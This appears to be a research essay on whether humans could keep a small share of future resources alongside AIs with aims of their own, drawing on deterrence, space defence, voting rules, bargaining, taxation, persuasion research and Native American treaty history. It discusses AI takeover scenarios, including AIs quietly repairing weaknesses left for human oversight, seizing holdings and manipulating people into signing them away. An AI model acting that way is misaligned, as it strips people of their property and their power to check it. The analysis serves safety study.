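North Korea has an economy less than a hundredth the size of the United States' and perhaps several dozen nuclear warheads to America's several thousand, yet few people think invading it would be worth the losses. The warheads may not be the only deterrent, since North Korea could shell Seoul with artillery before it had them, and China has backed the country since 1950.

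Weak groups without nuclear weapons have also inflicted large losses on conquerors. In his AXRP interview, Assadi pointed to insurgencies and suggested that humans could "blow up some stuff that the AIs want on our way out". Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' property was, the easier it would be for humans to destroy something valuable, but he thought that AIs might be far better at security. Assadi said he had no strong view.

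The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989, and the United States left in 2021, though each could have destroyed the country. The insurgents outlasted them partly because both occupiers held back. The insurgents hid among civilians whom the occupiers did not want to massacre, and they had shelter across the border. The occupiers also wanted a working country under a friendly government, which they could not get by killing or driving out the population. An AI that wanted only the land and did not care about the people on it would face none of these limits.

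### When the strong can disarm the weak

Nuclear deterrence depends on the chance that a weapon survives an attack and reaches its target. If an AI could find and disable each weapon with 99% reliability, a holder with 100 weapons would still have a 63% chance of landing at least one. At 99.99% reliability, that chance would fall to 1%. Both figures assume that the weapons fail independently. A single flaw in their shared control software could disable all of them, and in the standard case AIs would have written that software.

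An arsenal that could hurt an AI but not survive its attack might be worse than none. *Colder Wars*, an online essay on war between stars, explains why some Americans in the early Cold War favoured striking the Soviet Union first. A nuclear attack could come from many places at once and devastate its target, with no defence and almost no warning. Striking first lost its appeal once each side had weapons that would survive to hit back. Humans with a few exposed missiles would give an AI a reason to attack but could not punish it for attacking.

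Humans would also gain nothing by retaliating after they had lost their share, so an AI might not believe they would. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests handing the decision to AI systems programmed to retaliate regardless. It compares them to "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for launching missiles after a strike that killed the country's leaders, but predicts that they would answer small violations with small punishments. Humans would then depend on these systems staying loyal.

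The weak might instead ask the strong to stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences so that each side remained exposed to the other. Forethought thinks that parties to a deal about future resources might likewise each keep a way to disable the other's capabilities. Either party would then need a much bigger lead to gain from breaking the deal.

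For humans, this would mean that AIs left some of their own systems open to human interference. The arrangement would require little human industry, but the AIs could quietly repair the weakness, and humans might not find out until they tried to exploit it. Forethought itself worries that a party could secretly build the technology for breaking away. A party could also withdraw openly, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

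### Defence and distance in space

Technology might protect a weak holder better than threats could, if it gave defenders a large enough advantage. Suppose a holder spends a fraction x of a holding worth H on defence, and an attacker has to spend a times as much to overcome it. Taking the holding does not pay when

a × x × H ≥ H, which means a ≥ 1/x

A holder who used 1% of its resources for defence would be safe from a profit-seeking attacker if a were at least 100, whether it held one star or a million galaxies, because the size of the holding cancels out. The same defence might not stop an attacker who simply wanted the holder gone, since an AI with billions of galaxies could use up one galaxy to empty another.

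Forethought's essay on path-dependence suggests that a defence advantage of this kind could be permanent. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found new weapons, but at technological maturity there would be nothing important left to invent. If star systems were strongly defensible at that point, even fairly weak owners could keep them indefinitely, and after the first allocation they would change hands only through sale or gift. Small holders would also no longer have to worry that an AI had secret technology in reserve, provided that humans had the mature designs too.

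Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the physical case in 2026, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. They imagine a war between two civilisations that are 2.5 million light years apart, each using all the energy of a galaxy and with equally mature technology. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

- **Lasers** arrive without warning. Wiblin's figure of 10³⁵ watts would be enough to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. It could hit a planet on a predictable orbit, but not a habitat that changed course at random.
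- **Fast projectiles** can steer towards a moving target. One travelling at 90% of light speed would give about a quarter of a million years of warning if the defender saw its launch, and a push sideways would make it miss.
- **Invasion fleets** have to slow down on arrival, which would make them conspicuous for thousands of years. They would then face a whole civilisation's industry with only what they had carried.

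Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would probably survive and that the attacker would spend more than it could win.

How hard a projectile is to deflect depends on how early the defender sees it. To make one travelling at 90% of light speed miss the Earth, a defender would have to push it sideways at about 0.2 metres a second if it were a light year away, but at 1.6 kilometres a second if it were only a light hour away.

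*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous web page that reviews Millidge's physics, objects that even a short-range push would take a lot of energy. Deflecting a million-tonne projectile enough to miss a small target from a light hour away would take about 10²⁰ joules. But getting the projectile up to speed would take more than 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker would still use about a million times as much energy as the defender.

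The same page includes the objection that laser beams spread. A spot's radius is 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the transmitter's width. With near-infrared light, the beam from a transmitter 1,000 km wide would have a radius of about 29 million km at the other galaxy. Focusing it to a radius of 300 km would take a transmitter nearly 100 million km wide. The page's figure for the required width is at least a thousand times larger, which doesn't follow from its formula at that wavelength. With either figure, accounting for the spread makes attack harder, and the page's conclusion is also that defence probably wins.

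Its most damaging objection for a small share is that Millidge assumes equal opponents. A defender with the same resources and technology as the attacker already has matching power, so this assumption partly guarantees the result. The calculation above suggests that a gap in size alone need not matter, but a gap in skill would lower *a*, perhaps by a lot.

*Colder Wars* reaches the opposite conclusion about who wins. It describes an attacker throwing a comet or a small moon at a planet from any direction, with lasers on the projectile's surface to protect it. Shattering the projectile late would not help, because the pieces would keep coming. If the attacker used a comet from the victim's own solar system, the victim would not know whom to punish, so threats of retaliation would deter much less. The essay acknowledges that planetary defences might still win.

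The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are discussing the defence of different things. *Colder Wars* asks how to save one planet. Wiblin grants that a planet is a sitting target and that his argument holds only for a mature civilisation spread over countless moving habitats, which he says humans are "emphatically not".

The defender's advantage also shrinks at short range, since nearby attackers have more recent information and shorter supply lines. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, a journal article on American military strategy, Goodman argues that current technology favours attackers in space and makes conflict there more likely. So the place where humans now live, and where any transition to AI control would happen, is probably among the hardest to defend.

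The same logic suggests that humans should want their share to be one remote galaxy with no AIs in it, which would be much easier to hold than an equal number of stars scattered among AI-owned ones. Isolation might also remove the reasons to fight. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum essay, notes that Bolivia and Bhutan never go to war, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. The expansion of space already puts the farthest galaxies beyond reach, and in time it would isolate any galaxy that gravity did not bind to its neighbours.

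Distance would not protect a small share from every danger. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) gives the examples of self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. If there were many independent civilisations, the chance that one of them had set off such a disaster would grow over time. An AI that wanted humans' resources would have no reason to destroy those resources this way. But if such weapons were possible, even a tiny civilisation might be able to build one, which would give the AIs a strong reason not to leave humans alone in a distant galaxy.

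A galaxy-wide defence would also need sensors, lasers and factories that, in the standard case, only AIs could run. So even if defence had an overwhelming advantage over attack, it would protect humans only if the AIs guarding their share were loyal to them.

### Vetoes and unequal votes

A legal right can give a small owner power without force or great wealth. When the British government privatised companies in the 1980s, it kept a "golden share" in several of them, with a face value of £1, which let it block a foreign takeover. Humans might hold a similar share in the future's resources, with no say in how the AIs ran things but a veto over any change to what humans own.

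Equal votes are weaker than a veto, but they can give small members unusual influence. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people and California about 39 million, but each elects two US senators. Under the Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Alaska therefore has a little more protection than Assadi's example suggests, though other states could still outvote its two senators.

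A vote's influence depends on how the other votes are divided. Suppose two AI blocs have 49 votes each, humans have 2, and a motion needs 51. Any two of the three can pass a motion and none can pass one alone, so humans have as much influence as either bloc. But in the early European Economic Community, Luxembourg's vote had no influence on decisions that needed 12 votes out of 17. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

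Humans could also hold a veto, so that AIs could not act without human approval. American nuclear weapons have locks that open only with a code, which gives leaders control over soldiers who could easily overpower them. But a lock only slows down someone who has both the weapon and plenty of time. An AI could build a new machine without the lock, so the veto would restrain it only when getting round the veto would cost more than it would gain, and that cost is part of c.

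All of these rights need an enforcer. The British government's golden shares were binding because courts upheld them, and in 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against the one in BAA, an airport operator. The two AI blocs could use their 98 votes to abolish the humans' two. In the standard case, only AIs could stop this, and they might do so because they use the same rules to settle their own disputes. Assadi makes this argument about property, and it is no stronger for votes. If all the AIs agreed to ignore a human veto, the veto would protect humans only to the extent that ignoring it caused the AIs trouble.

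### Deals that depend on not knowing who will win

Humans might bargain for protection while they still have leverage. Forethought argues that some deals are possible only while both sides are unsure who will win. Similarly, a homeowner can insure against a lightning strike only before it happens.

Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each has 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each side cares equally about every tenfold increase, it would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because going from 1 to 100 is the same hundredfold increase as going from 100 to 10,000. An even split would give each side 5,000. The gain from a deal shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict, and a side with more than about a 92% chance of winning would refuse to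 split evenly.

A small share is much easier to agree on than an even split. If one of the two sides is an AI, the same figures give the most the AI would give up for certainty.

| AI's chance of winning | Most it would give up if each tenfold increase matters equally | Most it would give up if every unit matters equally |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 10% |
| 99% | 8.8% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
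| 99.99% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Even an AI that wanted every unit of resources and was 99.99% sure of winning would give up 0.01% to avoid a fight, and 0.01% is the share policy C gives humans. So humans could probably still negotiate a small share long after they had lost any chance of an equal one.

Getting the AI to keep the deal would be much harder, because of the commitment problem. Forethought thinks that sanctions or a bad reputation would hardly deter a party confident of taking nearly everything. One remedy is for the parties to gain power at a similar pace, so that each can always punish the other's small violations. This works only if they can see each other's capabilities, no single betrayal is decisive, and both are patient. A single betrayal would probably be decisive against humans with a small share, unless defence had a large advantage over attack.

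Another remedy is a short deal with a promise to renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But Forethought notes that any new terms would reflect the balance of power when they were negotiated. Humans would be renegotiating their share after losing their leverage. Forethought is "fairly unsure" that a deal between great powers could hold, though more hopeful than not.

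It also doubts that people would be wise enough to make such deals well. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the country's wealth, and most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold theirs almost at once for very little. Forethought suggests capping how much of their future resources people could commit, perhaps at 10%, and letting an impartial body cancel deals that were clearly foolish from the start. But that power to cancel would also give a powerful AI a legal way to get out of its deals with humans.

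After Forethought and finm (2026) summarised the paper in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested taking later review much further. The parties could agree on general principles and trust wiser successors to apply them fairly, instead of fixing terms now. He suspected that wise deals would look quite different from anything in the paper. This approach is risky for a small holder because the successors would probably be AIs, whose fairness is in doubt. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, would rather the powers agreed not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely, which would also let humans keep their present leverage for longer.

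### A large risky share or a small safe one

Humans bargaining early might have to choose between a bigger share and a safer one. Suppose they could have 10% of all resources with a 1% annual risk of losing everything they held, or 0.1% with a 0.01% annual risk. If h is the annual risk, the expected holding after T years is the share multiplied by (1 − h)^T, the chance that humans still have it.

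| Years | Expected holding, 10% share | Expected holding, 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 0.099% |
| 460 | 0.098% | 0.096% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 0.09% |

The larger share has the higher expected holding for about 460 years. By 1,000 years, humans would have a 90% chance of still holding the smaller share but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of still holding the larger one, so the smaller share's expected holding would be about 200 times higher.

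Averages make the larger share look too good, because they count resources that people may not need. If 0.1% is already ample, only the chance of keeping enough matters, and the smaller share gives a better chance from the first year. Someone who valued every galaxy equally might see no difference over the long run. Each option gives the same expected total over all future years, equal to owning everything for ten years, though the larger share delivers it sooner.

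Nobody knows whether a smaller share would be safer. A larger one would tempt AIs more, but it could also give humans more resources for defence. If humans could turn the extra resources into early warning and widely scattered habitats, the 10% share might also have the lower annual risk. But if AIs ran everything that humans owned, the extra resources would make the share more tempting without making it harder to take.

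## Could humans lose the share without anyone breaking the law?

Weapons, distance and vetoes protect humans only against someone who tries to take their holding. Owners can also lose property legally, when their investments fall behind, their taxes exceed their income, or they agree to a bad sale. An AI might find these routes more tempting than open seizure because they reduce both c and r in the restraint condition. Nobody has to fight, and the other AIs see no theft that might make them fear for their own property.

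### Falling behind in a growing economy

AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owning capital would keep humans in control of an AI economy. He compares humans to the landed aristocracies on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, who owned almost all the capital and dominated politics. Nobody was better placed to make the huge investments in factories, canals and railways that industry needed. Yet within a century or two aristocrats had become minor figures at best, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

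One reason, in his view, is that capital changed its form. For centuries it was mostly farmland, and then the best returns suddenly came from mills and mines. Industrialists who began with a small loan overtook families who owned whole counties. AI might likewise make computing power far more valuable than most of what people own now. Buying a little of everything would not fully solve the problem, because an index fund holds established companies, and in a technological revolution most of the growth goes to new ones. Many of those grow so fast on their own profits that they hardly need outside investors.

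Millidge also expects investors to lose gains to whoever understands the new businesses. A feudal landlord could take nearly all of a tenant's surplus because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. But an industrialist knew much better than the landlord what a factory would earn on the same field, so he could pay the going rent and keep the difference. Human investors would be in the landlord's position with almost any business that AIs ran.

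Small losses of ownership can add up. If humans began with everything and lost 1% of their remaining share to AIs in each round of investment, they would own half after 69 rounds and 0.01%, the share in policy C, after about 920. Millidge thinks incumbents have historically kept less than half of the new value. If humans lost half of their share in each round, they would fall below 0.01% after 14.

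The small-share proposal allows humans' fraction to fall, and Millidge himself thinks people might live far better than today while their fraction shrank towards zero. Suppose the whole economy grew by 30% a year and human wealth by 20%. After a century, humans who started out owning everything would own about 0.03%, but they would be about 80 million times richer.

The aristocrats' history gives some support to this more cheerful reading, since many of their heirs are still rich. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) follows Britain's hereditary peers through probate records, which list what people owned when they died. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, an article on the same research, the peers' average wealth fell from a peak of more than £20 million in today's money in the early 20th century to about £5 million. The fall began only between the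 world wars, and the researchers found no link between it and the price of farmland. Higher inheritance taxes were associated with smaller recorded estates, but the researchers attribute this mainly to tax avoidance. If they are right, the records exaggerate the losses.

British peers are a favorable example, though, because many aristocrats elsewhere lost their estates to revolutions. A peer whose rents fell could also take a job or marry an heiress, while humans in the standard case would have no similar options.

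Humans would be hurt if the price of the things they need rose faster than their income. In the example above, suppose the price of energy rose by 25% a year because AIs kept bidding for it. Human income would buy 4% less energy each year, and after a century it would buy less than 2% of what it did at the start, despite being 80 million times larger. People who owned power stations would avoid this, since the stations would produce the same energy whatever its price. Land and energy are therefore safer to hold than money or shares. Similarly, a pensioner who rents in a booming city may have to leave even if her pension never falls, while one who owns her flat can stay, unless the city taxes her on the flat's current value.

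### Taxes that humans could not pay

Taxation is the most ordinary legal way to take someone's property, and if AIs set the law, a tax could take humans' property without mentioning humans. The AIs could, for example, tax land according to what its most profitable user could earn from it, much as followers of the 19th-century American economist Henry George recommend. An AI with a data centre on a plot could pay the tax from its earnings, but a person who lived on the same plot would owe the same amount and earn nothing from the land. A tax on energy or matter would have a similar effect, and could even apply to the carbon in a human body if someone else could use it more profitably.

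A modest rate would use up a holding slowly. If the holding returned 2% a year and its owner owed 3%, it would shrink by 1% a year. An owner who began with a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have one star left after about 2,500 years.

Young people today could gain by voting to take pensioners' savings. They don't, because they expect to be old themselves, they care about their parents, and it would be hard to organise against old people's power. AIs might have none of these reasons to spare humans. If AIs had votes, they could easily outnumber humans and pass any tax they liked.

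The usual reply, like Assadi's argument about theft, is that the AIs could use the same device on one another. This reply works well against a special tax on humans, but less well against a steady tax that productive owners can easily pay, because governments already tax nearly everyone and people still invest. Such a tax would be a weak precedent for robbing AIs, so d in the formula r = u × d × W might be close to zero. Assadi's case for stable property still helps somewhat, because a tax on land that earned nothing would also ruin AIs that had become obsolete. Any AI that expected to become obsolete would therefore want an exemption for modest holdings, which might also cover humans.

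Taxing AIs for humans' benefit could also put humans' share at risk. If a legislature has the power to take half of every AI's income, AIs that later gained control of the legislature could use that power on humans. *Dos Capital*, an online essay criticising a proposal for heavy taxes on wealth in an AI economy, calls such taxes the central "nice" case of not respecting private property, and asks why anyone would expect ownership of whole galaxies to last indefinitely.

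### Signing it away

Humans might also give up their share by agreement. According to *On Owning Galaxies*, an advanced AI that nominally respected property rights could surely find some legally binding way to get people to sign everything over. The essay offers no experiment to support this forecast.

Jan Kulveit, who studies how AI might weaken human control of society, compares humans' position to a five-year-old's. Parents can change what a child wants by force or trickery, but often they only have to point out consequences or introduce the child to something new. A child of religious parents will probably believe in their god. The child also knows too little to spot a bad bargain. If AIs understood humans as well as parents understand small children, humans might sell their share in a legally voluntary sale because the buyer had taught them to want what it offered.

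The comparison best fits the gap in knowledge. It fits motives less well, since most parents love their children and expect them to grow up.

Researchers have begun to measure how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a non-political chat.

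The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
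|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The people it talked to mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

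In the fourth experiment, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is more reassuring about elections, where a campaign has to keep voters persuaded until polling day, than about property, where a signature can bind someone who regrets it a week later. An owner who repeatedly refuses an offer can also still lose everything by accepting it once.

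The study shows that AI can out-argue skilled humans in short text conversations between strangers, but not that it can persuade people to ruin themselves financially. A pound is much less to lose than a home, and people who volunteer for online surveys may be easier to persuade than someone guarding the family's last asset.

Humans could ask their own AI advisers to check every offer. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, when both sides have the best systems, influence goes to whoever builds and controls those systems, because they can decide what the models will argue for. In the standard case, the AIs would build and control them.

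Kulveit suggests that the law might also have to shield human minds from some kinds of influence, as it already shields children, though he isn't sure this would work. A narrower protection is to stop owners from selling at all. English aristocrats guarded against spendthrift heirs with "strict settlements", which let each heir live off the family estate but not sell it. In 1882 Parliament gave the heirs power to sell the land, although the proceeds still belonged to the settlement. Humans could put their holding under a similar rule, but whoever made the law could remove it, as Parliament did.

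### When states and markets no longer need people

Humans might also keep legal title to everything they own but lose all influence over what happens to it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen to everyone without any AI plotting to seize power. Machines would outcompete humans as workers, decision-makers, artists and even companions, and each firm or government would have ordinary reasons to choose them.

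Kulveit and colleagues trace the effects of AI replacing people in the economy, culture and the state. Workers would lose their wages and their part in economic decisions. AI would produce much of what people read and watch. Until now, cultures that made their members unproductive tended to die out, but that check would weaken once production no longer depended on people. States have had reasons to keep their citizens educated and reasonably content, because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and a strike or a mutiny could bring a government down. A state with AI officials and revenue from AI companies would have much less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in each area to speed up losses in the others, until the process becomes effectively irreversible.

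*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that all humans would. People would still own capital after their wages had gone and could have superhuman AIs invest it for them. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who would be human. If AIs did earn wages, humans could tax them at more than 50%. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would be few enough to agree on a response. The notes therefore treat extreme concentration of power among humans as the more likely danger. They put the chance that everyone loses influence, even though engineers can make AIs do what people intend, at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe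 from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that an institution's AIs would probably serve the institution, and that the humans nominally in charge might just approve its decisions. He pointed out that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king now has almost no say in how it is raised or spent. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that formal power would be enough. But the notes' argument has a more basic weakness when applied to a small share, because it assumes that AIs work faithfully for their owners, while the standard case allows for AIs with aims of their own.

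English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II fled the country. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* counts only the feedback that makes things worse and leaves out resistance. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could set off major conflict before the AI arrives, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. If so, people might fight over their share while they still had some bargaining power, but that would help them only if they won terms that lasted after the power was gone.

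One forecast, opposite to Millidge's, is that capital will matter more after AI replaces labour. Today it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX started, and it had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX pulled far ahead. Rich buyers often can't recognise the best people, and the best people may not be for sale. An AI with the same talent could be copied for anyone who paid for the computers, so talented newcomers would lose the advantage that let industrialists overtake aristocrats.

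The two forecasts differ mainly in whom they assume the AIs work for. If the AIs work for their owners, whoever is rich at the start could stay ahead indefinitely. If the AIs keep what they earn, they are the newcomers in Millidge's story.

Even the first case would leave most people exposed, because most people live on their wages and own little. Humans as a group could hold far more than a small share while billions of them depended on what a few owners or governments chose to give. If the owners' wealth grew enough, giving away a small fraction of it could support everyone. If American billionaires own about $6 trillion, their wealth would have to double only 16 times before 1% of it could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth. But those billions would have no wages to fall back on if the giving stopped.

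## What has happened to weak groups that relied on promises?

Many weaker peoples have given up most of what they held in return for a promise that they could keep the rest. Native American nations made hundreds of such bargains with the United States over nearly a century, while their power relative to it kept falling. Their treaties are probably the fullest record of what happens to promises as the side that made them grows stronger.

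### Treaties and the balance of force

The new United States was deep in debt and had almost no army, so it mostly bought land instead of seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, warned that a war on behalf of a few settlers who had intruded on Indian land would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He thought it fairer and cheaper to send troops against the intruders. In terms of the restraint condition, the cost of seizing land (c) was far larger than the land's value (v). The Native nations could also turn to Britain or Spain, which still held territory on the continent.

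*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models relations between Native Americans and white settlers as a choice between fighting for land and paying for it. Shawn Regan explains in *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, published in The American Conservative, that disputes are more likely to turn violent when fighting becomes cheaper, and more likely to end in a bargain when land rights are clear. Farming nations in the East had boundaries that their neighbours recognised. Nations on the Plains followed the bison and found it harder to enforce a claim. After the Civil War, a standing army made fighting much cheaper and gave officers careers that depended on fighting.

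The counts roughly fit this account. *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. A newspaper column quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* says that battles outnumbered treaties over the three decades after 1840, then soared while treaties ceased. Congress abolished formal treaty-making in 1871, so the end of treaties is weaker evidence than it looks. American Indian magazine's *1871* notes that Congress agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified.

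Nations may have been coerced into signing treaties even in decades with few battles. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020), an economics paper closely related to Anderson and McChesney's, points out that coercion without open war is still violence. A weakening nation might sign worse treaties without fighting. Suppose land is worth 100 to each side, and a war would cost each side 20. If the nation has a 50% chance of winning, both sides expect to gain 30 from a war, so both would prefer a sale at any price between 30 and 70. If its chance falls to 10%, the nation expects to lose 10 by fighting and would give up the land for nothing to avoid a war.

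Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used software to compare the wording of about 600 agreements between the United States and American Indian nations from 1784 to 1911, placing each on a scale from mild to harsh. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the nations weaker. He found little sign that the reform of 1871, which gave the House of Representatives more say, changed the terms. Spirling concludes that specific institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, likewise concluded that the government used its military strength to push down the prices it paid.

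Spirling's scale measures what the treaties demanded, but not whether anyone kept them. Sometimes the government wanted to keep its word but couldn't control its own citizens. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts how General Josiah Harmar evicted Americans who had settled on treaty land in the 1780s, but more arrived. By 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and several other nations had formed an alliance in response.

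### Cherokee removal

In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not given up. Many Cherokee took up the kind of farming Jefferson recommended, and by 1828 the nation had a written constitution and a newspaper. None of this protected them once Georgia wanted their land, which it wanted even more after gold was discovered there.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory. The state ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1835 federal negotiators signed a removal treaty with a small faction that had no authority from the Cherokee government. In 1838 the army began forcing out the rest, about 16,000 people, and historians commonly estimate that 4,000 of them died.

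Assadi treats removal as a departure from Jefferson's policy, which he thinks was working. He attributes the change to Jackson's racist ideology and to the government's inability to keep settlers out. He is right about the settlers but overstates the change in policy. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would acquire the Indian land within the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. A year later Jefferson privately suggested letting influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, so that they would sell land to pay what they owed. The harsher treaty terms that Spirling finds also began before Jackson took office in 1829.

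Assadi also argues that removal was a mistake in purely selfish terms, because nations farther west could no longer trust the United States. The Seminole of Florida fought removal for seven years, in a war that was expensive for the government. But western nations went on signing treaties for another three decades, many of them because they had no better option, even when they distrusted the government.

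Removal was less complete where settlers wanted the land less. In Michigan, only 651 of about 8,000 Indigenous people moved west, and by 1850 some 6,000 lived on reservations or on land they had bought with payments for earlier cessions. Michigan's climate and soil attracted fewer settlers than Georgia's, so v was lower.

### Treaties that required consent

The Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867 gave the Kiowa and Comanche, whom the Apache later joined, a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. Under the treaty, no sale of the shared land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed.

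In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to divide the reservation into individual plots and sell more than two million acres of "surplus" land. The government's agent certified that there were 562 adult men, which made 456 enough. But a payment roll from early 1893 listed 639 men aged 21 or over and 725 over 18, which left the agreement 23 signatures short by the first count and 87 short by the second. The Indians also complained that interpreters had promised $2.50 an acre, when the terms allowed only about $1. In 1899 a council of 571 men asked Congress to reject the agreement. Congress ratified an altered version the next year, in a section added to a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

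Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, and the president opened the land to settlers while the case was on appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). The justices did not consider whether enough men had signed, because they held that Congress had "plenary authority" over tribal property and that courts could not question Congress's motives. The Court accepted that Congress had a moral obligation to keep its treaties in good faith, and presumed that it would break them only when circumstances justified it. The tribes now held their land by permission in law as well as in fact, the position Hume had described.

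Congress had reserved 480,000 acres of grazing land for the tribes to share, but in 1906 it agreed to sell that too. The tribes received an award of about $2 million in 1955, more than 50 years after the president opened the reservation to settlers.

The Lakota, a branch of the Sioux, had a similar guarantee. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868), the United States set aside a reservation that included the Black Hills and promised that no shared land would change hands unless three-quarters of the men signed. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and miners rushed in. After the Lakota and their allies destroyed George Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in 1876, Congress cut off the food supplies the Lakota depended on and would not restore them until the Lakota gave up the hills. About a tenth of the men signed, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains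 cites this as a notable example of consent obtained through manipulation.

In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million for the Black Hills plus interest since 1877, more than $100 million in all. The Court had presumed Congress's good faith in 1903, but this time it declined to. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land, and the fund has since grown to more than $1 billion.

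Weak groups have sometimes used old promises to recover more than money. In 1974 a federal judge found that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the harvestable salmon. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never dissolved the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma. A written guarantee can therefore be worth having long after the stronger side has stopped honouring it. But the tribes needed sympathetic judges in the stronger side's own courts, and Congress can still override an Indian treaty.

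### India's princes

Assadi claims more broadly that conquerors seldom take everything. In his AXRP interview, he says the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because keeping them made Mexico easier to govern. He also cites Yelü Chucai, an adviser who persuaded the Mongols to tax Chinese farmers instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. Both conquerors gained from leaving people in place, so these examples support Thompson's argument about patient predators better than they support Assadi's about the fear of being next.

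British India is a mixed case. Some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, as Assadi says, but between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and took the large state of Awadh on the grounds that its ruler governed badly. Resentment of these annexations helped cause the rebellion of 1857. The next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and to seek no more territory. The British largely kept that promise until they left in 1947, partly because they had seen that annexations could provoke rebellion and partly because loyal princes helped them rule.

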